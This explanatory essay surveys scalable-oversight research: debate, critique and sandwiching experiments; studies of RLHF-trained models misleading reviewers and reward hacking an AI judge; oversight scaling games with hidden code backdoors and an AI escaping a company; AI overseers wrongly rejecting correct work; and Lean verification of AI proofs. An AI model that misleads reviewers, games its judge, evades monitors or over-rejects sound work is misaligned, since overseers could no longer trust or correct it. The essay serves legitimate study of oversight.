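If human review limits how much software a company can produce, faster coding should increase finished products by less than it increases code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier and estimated the combined effect of autocomplete and two types of coding agent:

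| Activity | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that increasing one is of little use without increasing the other.

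In the standard economic model behind that estimate, even unlimited free code would increase output by only a limited amount. If coding accounts for a share s of spending and σ is the elasticity, output can grow by a factor of at most (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)). With s at one half and σ at 0.25, the limit is about 1.26, a gain of 26%. The limit would rise if AI also took over some of the reviewing.

However, releases are a crude measure of output. A team that publishes one version a month could triple the improvements in each version without publishing more often. The data also cover only public projects and do not separate review from the other work that precedes a release. At the company He and colleagues studied, review did not hold back most of the code. So many pull requests no longer waited for a human reviewer that the share developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%.

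Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. New apps became more common in most of the four online marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. People may need more time to discover the apps, or many of the apps may not be worth using, in which case faster review would only have released them sooner.

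## Experiments in which AI helps people judge AI

Most of the developers who approved code at He and colleagues' company could have judged any one pull request properly given enough time. Oversight is harder when reviewers must judge work they could not do themselves, however long they had. Methods meant to help them are called scalable oversight, most of which use a second AI, or another copy of the same one, to show reviewers where to look.

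These methods rely on checking work being easier than doing it. A shop manager who can't write tax software can still see that it made a mistake if someone shows her a receipt on which it charged tax twice.

### Keeping the experts until the end

To find out whether a method helps, researchers need to know which answers are right, even though the method is meant for work that nobody can mark. They get around this by choosing a task that experts can mark and keeping the experts out until the end. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call this design "sandwiching" and trace it to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra and a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues. The model sits between two groups of people, one less capable than it is at the task and one able to judge it:

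1. Non-experts do the task or judge the model's work unaided, which gives a baseline.
2. Non-experts try again with the method under test.
3. Experts, who have taken no part so far, score the results.

A common measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (result with help − baseline) / (best achievable result − baseline)

If non-experts are right 60% of the time alone and 81% with help, and experts are right 90% of the time, the method closes 21 points of the 30-point gap between non-experts and experts, or 70%.

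Many newer experiments replace the people with models, because AI judges are cheap enough to use in thousands of trials. Ye and Benton, for example, used Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert on short stories written by a much smaller model. Results from AI judges are only indirect evidence of what people would do.

### Critiques

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model describes what is wrong with an answer. Saunders and colleagues tested critiques of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of model-written code in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in both studies critiques helped people find flaws, but critics sometimes invented problems. An invented problem can lead a reviewer to spoil a correct answer, which is the s in the formula for residual error. Saunders and colleagues also found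 that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were better critics.

Elasky and colleagues used AI judges to test when a critique is useful. A stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles and argued for each answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In one of the two conditions compared, the judge was also given a critic's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. The researchers knew which answers were correct because they could run the programs and compare the puzzle answers with the solutions.

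In three of the five pairs of models they tried, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. In the other two pairs the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. A critic may therefore help only when it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks its objections. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but both conditions are plausible for people too. An employee at the shop can quickly check a critique that cites the 30-day limit in the returns policy, but can do little with one that calls the reply "potentially misleading".

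A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. Further rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, added nothing measurable, so a reviewer with many cases to judge could save time by reading only one critique for each.

Critics can also help during training, when an AI judge's decisions determine what a model learns. The model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as its judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

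In a second version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. If the solver earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the known answers.

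The two-point gain in accuracy is small. Staying near the peak matters more, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall and training should stop. But the method needed careful tuning. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, critics did learn to win with spurious objections.

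### Debate before a human judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that when one model defends a false answer, the other can expose it. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

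*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human judges. Each question was about a science-fiction story and had two possible answers. The AI debaters could read the story and quote from it, but the judge could not read it. The debaters argued for three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. The judge then chose an answer and gave a confidence level.

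| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who had read the story were right at least 89% of the time, so the debates made up for most of what human judges missed by not reading it. Letting judges ask questions during a debate made no difference. Judges were right more often when they were more confident. They were at least 75% sure of their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right. An organisation could accept those answers and send the rest to an expert.

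Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the most convincing one. This made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard a single advocate. In debates, the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent, while a lone advocate for a false answer had nobody to contradict it.

These results depended much on the verified quotations, however. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could have invented a different plot and the judge could not have found out. The judges also lacked only information, so a debater could help them by finding the right passage. Judges of a more capable AI may have all the information and still not understand it. When Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 on tasks where the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate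 was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a test without a hidden text in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They asked 507 people about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, received one of several kinds of help, and chose again. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a conversation with a single advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

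This supports Khan and colleagues' finding that debate helps people more than a lone advocate does, but the effect looks much weaker. With about 100 people in each of the five conditions, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only left people unsure. The 16-point rise probably overstates how much people learned from the debates.

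Results for AI judges were mixed. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human supervisors and doubtful for weaker AI ones, which fairly summarizes who improved. But GPT-5.2 was far more accurate before reading a debate than the people were afterwards, so anyone who only wanted the right answers to these questions would have done better to ask GPT-5.2 directly.

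### Breaking a judgement into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge pieces of it. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues used this approach to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They divided "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 short rules, such as not offering financial advice. A rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, then recorded whether it had. For factual questions, Sparrow showed a web excerpt beside its answer so that raters could compare the two without doing their own research.

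After training on these judgements, Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of such conversations. When it gave evidence, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the excerpt 78% of the time. The 8% reflects the training method and the choice of rules as well as the division into parts, so it doesn't show how much the division alone contributed. The division does give raters clearer questions to answer, such as "Did it claim to have a body?" instead of "Was this a good reply?"

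Checking each part separately can miss faults that appear only in the whole. Glaese and colleagues found that their training made Sparrow follow the rules better but could also amplify biases that show up only across many conversations. A checker's mistakes also add up. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps will object to at least one step in a sound 20-step analysis about a third of the time (1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33). Software can check each step of a formal mathematical proof without such errors, but most work has no equivalent.

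*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* identifies two rates that matter when a person checks claims this way: how often a check would pass a false claim even if she did it correctly, and how often she does it incorrectly. A shop could estimate both for an employee who compares a refund date with the returns policy. Done correctly, the comparison will rarely pass a false date, but the employee may read the wrong line.

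It can be hard to know which part to check. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce a disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. For example, if two models disagree about whether a customer qualifies for a refund, they might establish that the answer depends on whether her kettle arrived on 2 March or 12 March, which an employee can look up. The method gives the judge a second opinion, as debate does, along with a question the judge can answer. The study reports that it helped weaker judges. It won't help if both models make the same mistake, because they won't disagree.

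### Training on approval and convincing mistakes

All of these methods assume that a reviewer's approval is at least a rough guide to quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds when a developer trains a model to win approval, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The reward came from software that imitated human approval, which for programs only checked whether the code passed the two easiest tests. People then judged 250 answers from before training and 250 from after, with ten minutes for each program and three minutes for each question, too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully.

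The training barely changed how often the models were right. But people accepted many more of their wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the reviewers' catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. The trained models were better at fabricating believable evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. The reviewers hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them after the models were trained than before.

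Researchers often cited this as a natural example of AI learning to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously challenged that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the experiment's code had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The software that gave the reward never received the passages. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers sound correct.

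They reran one of the three settings with complete passages and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, it learned almost nothing useful, but the reward hacking didn't return, so the original effect seems fragile. They did not repeat the study with human reviewers or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

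Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that cutting long inputs is common in training, and that hiding the passage imitated a person with too little time to check it. The second point has some force, because scalable oversight deals with judges who can't tell whether an answer is true, and the experiment shows what training on such a judge's approval can produce. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Developers normally want both the model and the judge to have the information they need, and supplying it reversed the result in the one setting tested.

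The concern that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead doesn't depend on this experiment. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept it, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). The study measured language and satisfaction, but not whether people made more mistakes as a result.

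Regular new feedback from an expert can limit the damage. Ye and Benton trained models against an AI grader that imitated an expert. They regularly collected the expert's written feedback on the model's latest work and retrained the grader on it. One model, which learned to plan safety experiments, matched the performance of direct expert supervision with a tenth as many expert judgements. Another, which learned to write short stories, recovered about 80% of that performance with up to 20 times fewer judgements. With a simple grader that was never updated, the two models recovered 39% and 8% respectively. Graders that learned only from the expert's scores, without the written reasons, were easier to exploit. The "expert" was a language model, but the result suggests that scarce human reviewers would be well used checking the model's latest work often and explaining their objections.

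### The gap between overseer and system

How well these methods work also depends on how much more capable the system is than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict who will win. If the overseer has rating E_G at a given game and the system trying to defeat oversight has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

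p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a deficit of 400 points gives about 9%. A model also has a general rating for overall ability. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a particular game rises in a straight line with general ability, between a floor where a model is too weak to play and a ceiling where more ability no longer helps. They then fitted these lines to results from games between AI models. With a general gap of 400 points, they estimated these chances of successful oversight:

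| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge could score 50% by guessing. The lines behind the estimates are more encouraging for debate, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In the code game, extra ability helped the systems that hid faults a lot and the overseers very little. This was mostly because stronger models were better at writing faults that worked, not at disguising them. The choice of task can therefore matter as much as the size of the gap in ability.

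A large gap in ability could also be crossed in stages. People or a trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee a stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For example, if each player's skill at a task rises point for point with general ability, the task might favour overseers enough to give one an even chance against a system 800 points above it. Adding one model halfway between them would give each of the two stages a 91% chance of success, or 83% overall. If the task favours neither side at equal ability, the chance of success is about 1% without the extra stage and slightly lower with it.

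These estimates come from simplified games between models that are now well out of date, and the researchers had to instruct the models to deceive. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that a model often considered that it might be under evaluation, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. The calculation for stages also assumes that failure at one stage doesn't make failure at the next more likely, which is doubtful if the models in the chain have similar blind spots.

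### Checkers who miss the same errors

Two checkers who each miss 20% of errors let only 4% through if their misses are unrelated, as with two lawyers checking the same brief. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 20% still get through. For cases in between, let m be the share that each misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical:

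share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, 12% of errors get past both, three times the 4% you would get by multiplying the two rates. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people caught few of the dangerous commands that the auto mode classifier had missed. The same concern applies to automated code review when one model both writes and checks the code.

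Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that shared weaknesses can keep judges from benefiting from discussion. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed five models with different assigned personas. The researchers gave some judges true background beliefs and others false ones. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. Accuracy in mixed panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. In panels of copies, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though that drop may be due to chance.

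How often judges changed their minds helps explain the difference. In seven-member panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no clear difference to its accuracy. A different model is therefore probably a better choice for a second AI checker than another copy of the first.

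People who discuss a case can also lose their independence. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' separate votes, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Groups that discussed the case after reading the debate did no better than before their discussion. Collecting votes first takes little effort and records disagreement that discussion might remove.

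An AI critique can create a similar problem by directing every reviewer to the same points. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) warn in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that early judgements of a scientific paper may anchor later ones, so adding reviewers does not stop a single review from swaying the decision. If four reviewers read the same AI critique before scoring a paper, a conference that counted their scores as four independent opinions would be overconfident.

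*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference on AI. Participants said that the reviews found technical errors that people had overlooked, but warned that the reviews could also mislead human reviewers. The same review can do both, because a reader who follows up the objections it raises has less time to look for others.

A checker's errors can also be correlated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that when an AI assessed several criticisms of a paper in one conversation, its early judgements influenced later ones. On one paper, the AI kept rating concerns about reproducibility as significant, while the experts mostly considered them marginal or insignificant. Starting a new conversation for each criticism would make the judgements more independent, but the model would have to reread the paper each time.

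People can form an opinion before reading the critique, but doing so did not protect participants in the heart-sound trial. It is more dependable to measure how many errors both checkers miss. If a team plants 100 errors and each checker misses 20, about four shared misses would suggest that their mistakes are unrelated. Close to 20 would mean that the second checker catches almost nothing that the first misses.

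### AI overseers that reject good work

Checkers can also fail by rejecting too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five AI overseers on restaurant recommendations that had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the overseers could always see customer reviews that revealed the fault. The researchers varied only the trace, an account of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken. It ranged from nothing to a detailed report, the most elaborate version of which included a claim that the model had double-checked the requirement at issue.

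Across 4,551 judgements, the overseers caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whatever the trace contained, so a confident account did not make them gullible. But some of them began to reject correct recommendations. The worst overseer wrongly rejected 58% of these at first and 96% as the trace became more detailed.

Chen and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's sensitivity from its criterion, while a single accuracy score combines them. Sensitivity is how well the overseer can tell good work from bad, and the criterion is how much doubt it needs before it rejects something. The traces hardly affected sensitivity, but they moved the criterion toward rejection, perhaps because a longer account contains more claims that the overseer can't confirm.

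The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, while two versions of Claude Opus barely changed. Missing labels caused part of the effect and were easy to add. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections of unlabelled evidence, the overseer said it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, although the three open-weight models still rejected some correct work. The experiment can't show how overseers would handle hidden errors, because evidence of every fault was on the screen.

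False alarms matter because people usually have to review them. Suppose an AI overseer screens 100 drafts, five of which are wrong, and sends the ones it rejects to an employee. If it catches all five errors but also rejects 58% of the correct drafts, she receives about 60 drafts. If it rejects 96% of the correct drafts, she receives about 96, so the overseer saves her almost no work, and she must still find the five errors among drafts that are nearly all fine.

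## Mathematical proofs too long for people to read

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a mathematical argument against fixed rules of logic. It doesn't tire as human reviewers do, and its result doesn't depend on how long or confident the argument is. In November 2026, several of these programs accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is far too long for anyone to read.

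Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Riemann conjectured that all the function's zeros, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of 1/2 and so lie on a single line in the complex plane. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) explains that this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Maier adds that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and they are almost always wrong.

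On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in the Lean language, but no conventional paper. He explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Someone reading ten pages every working day would need about 100 years to finish. Alpöge had guided the approach, but Claude outpaced him near the end, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

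### How Lean checks a step

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 as a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by calling the numbers 2m and 2n and noting that their sum is 2(m + n). A Lean proof also needs a definition of "even" and a theorem that justifies rewriting 2m + 2n as 2(m + n). If the author writes 2(m + n + 1) by mistake, no theorem justifies the step and Lean rejects the proof. She doesn't have to prove the rules of arithmetic, because a shared library called Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

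A small part of Lean called the kernel checks whether a proof is valid. The rest of Lean, or a language model, can search for a proof by any method, but every step must go to the kernel, which accepts it only if it follows from definitions, basic assumptions or results it has already accepted. Hallucinations therefore do little harm. If Claude relies on a theorem that doesn't exist, the kernel rejects the proof, whereas an invented case in a court filing stays there until somebody looks it up.

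Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them. Hales estimates the work on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

### Twenty lines for people to read

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but Lean's reference manual warns that this doesn't show that the formal statement is the intended one. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), which lists four things to check in any such proof: that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the theorem, that the code compiles, that this statement is what the code actually proves, and that the proof doesn't depend on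 a kernel bug.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement is one line of Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it is:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

The release also proves four related theorems, including the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements in total, and 24 with the list of basic assumptions. It tests the statements by removing one clause at a time. Without the clause about −2, −4 and −6, for example, the hypothesis would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2.

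The condition s ≠ 1 has a less obvious purpose. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis omitted the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) acknowledge in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The omission was harmless because the value isn't 0, but spotting it required knowledge of the subject.

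A statement that is accidentally false is also fairly safe, because nobody can prove it. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. The dangerous mistake is a statement that is too weak. If someone had added a condition that no zero can meet, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, but it would have no consequences for primes.

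The definitions used in a theorem's statement need checking too. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function before Alpöge's proof appeared. But AI has also produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly absent from Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

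Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume the main theorem had been checked.

### Assumptions and checkers

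A Lean author can declare any claim to be an axiom, and the kernel then accepts it without proof. A model could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it, so someone has to list the axioms a theorem depends on. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Someone also has to run the checker properly. Lean code can perform other actions on a computer while it compiles, so the manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore exported the proof as an inert file and ran the kernels on that file. They published their verdict the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked the proof separately on servers at the University of Waterloo, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann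 Hypothesis* (2026).

| | Lean and Mathlib communities | Rubinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Relied on Mathlib's vetted definition; two tools confirmed that the proved theorem matches it | Set out all five theorems and explained why they express the hypotheses |
| Compiling | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof | Compiled all 175,187 files without errors |
| Hidden assumptions | Compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Scanned the source files and listed the axioms |
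| Kernel | Ran the official kernel and several independent checkers | Ran every file through the official kernel, and the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems need through a second one |

Several checkers are better than one because a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that had let a false proof through, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). An independent second checker, like a different second AI critic, can catch errors the first one misses, provided the two don't share the same mistake.

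Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a mathematical proof that their checking method cannot accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) explains that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Claude thus helped write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and one of the programs that checked it. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but the official kernel accepted both proofs, and independently written checkers accepted Alpöge's. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

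A few of the checkers' results needed interpretation. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that five files exceeded one program's step limit and passed once he raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. A person who knew the software could see that neither result was evidence of an error.

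On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein checked it with six kernels, and all of them accepted it after a five-hour run. The theorems are worded identically, but the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland as saying that nobody on his side had formally checked that the versions are equivalent. This gap is small and concerns only the definitions.

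Computers are also limited in how much they can check. Buzzard didn't have enough memory to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a 96-core machine. Sutherland's check of the Riemann proof needs about 100 gigabytes of memory, which a university can provide but most individuals cannot. De Moura reports that one project already exceeds 50 million lines and that the current method for external checkers won't scale to the billion-line libraries that people are proposing.

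### A proof that people also understand

A correct proof can still leave mathematicians unable to explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide to the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to 13 simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years, according to Torres.

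Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). That is a fair description for most people, who will never run the check. But it differs from trusting an eminent professor because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without knowing or trusting the author.

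A written explanation can also be wrong even if the formal proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a model translating a written argument into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that the formal version of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't follow the written proof. Alpöge released the Riemann proof only in Lean, so this objection doesn't affect it, but mathematicians will have to check any guide to the proof that people or models write later.

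A paper on minimum spanning trees shows a different way to divide the work. Given a network of towns and the cost of each possible road, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that finds one without random choices and in linear time, meaning that the time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

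Simplifying an argument requires knowing which parts of it are essential, so the three people who do this kind of review can then teach the method and perhaps adapt it to other problems. Checking a proof with a kernel doesn't give anyone that understanding. Human verification is slower, though, and people can miss a subtle error, so a formal check would still be worth adding to a result that others will build on. The Riemann proof is going through both in the opposite order, with the formal check before the human review.

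### Tests as a partial substitute

Programmers can prove that software meets a formal specification, as with Breitner's checkers, but they usually rely on tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Just reading the original code in that time would have required a pace of about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day.

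Bun's existing tests run JavaScript programs and compare the results with the expected ones. These results should be the same whatever language Bun is written in, so the tests can serve as part of a specification for the new version. Where no test exists, an engineer can run the old and new versions on the same input and look for differences. Few projects have such a good reference. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against, and in a port, comparing the two versions won't reveal bugs they share.

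Tests also cover much less than a proof, since each test checks one input, while a proof that a function is correct covers every input included in its statement. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all give the right result, an engineer can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about one input in 1,000 (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a program that handles a million requests a day could still fail about a thousand times a day. Real requests may also differ from the tested ones, and an attacker will look for the rare input that fails. A model that can see the tests might write code that passes them but fails on most other inputs.

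Models can now write much of a proof, so proving software correct is probably worth the extra effort when the specification is short and stable and a failure would have serious consequences. For other software, good tests can make up for some of the decline in human code review, but someone still has to check what the tests leave out.

### When nobody can write down what correct means

Most text has no specification that a program could check. The shop could require that no reply promise a refund more than 30 days after purchase. Even this rule needs interpretation, because "we'd be glad to make an exception for you" may be a promise although it contains no number. Refusing every refund would also satisfy the rule. The manager could add that customers with faulty goods must get what the law entitles them to, but then someone has to determine whether the kettle was faulty and what the law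 requires.

Advice and policy are harder still. Whether a patient should have an operation depends on what he wants as well as on the medical facts. A government can measure whether a housing policy lowers rents, but voters disagree about how much new building they would accept in return. A formal target would settle that disagreement in favour of whoever wrote it.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no computer can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Their theorem concerns the general case, so experts may still agree on what one line about the zeta function means. But ordinary instructions are far more ambiguous than mathematical writing, whose terms have unusually precise definitions.

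Part of a task can have a specification even if the whole task does not. A program can confirm that a cited case exists and that a quotation appears in it, which leaves the lawyer more time to judge whether the case supports her argument. The shop's software can calculate the refund deadline and insert it in the reply, so the model never has to write the date.

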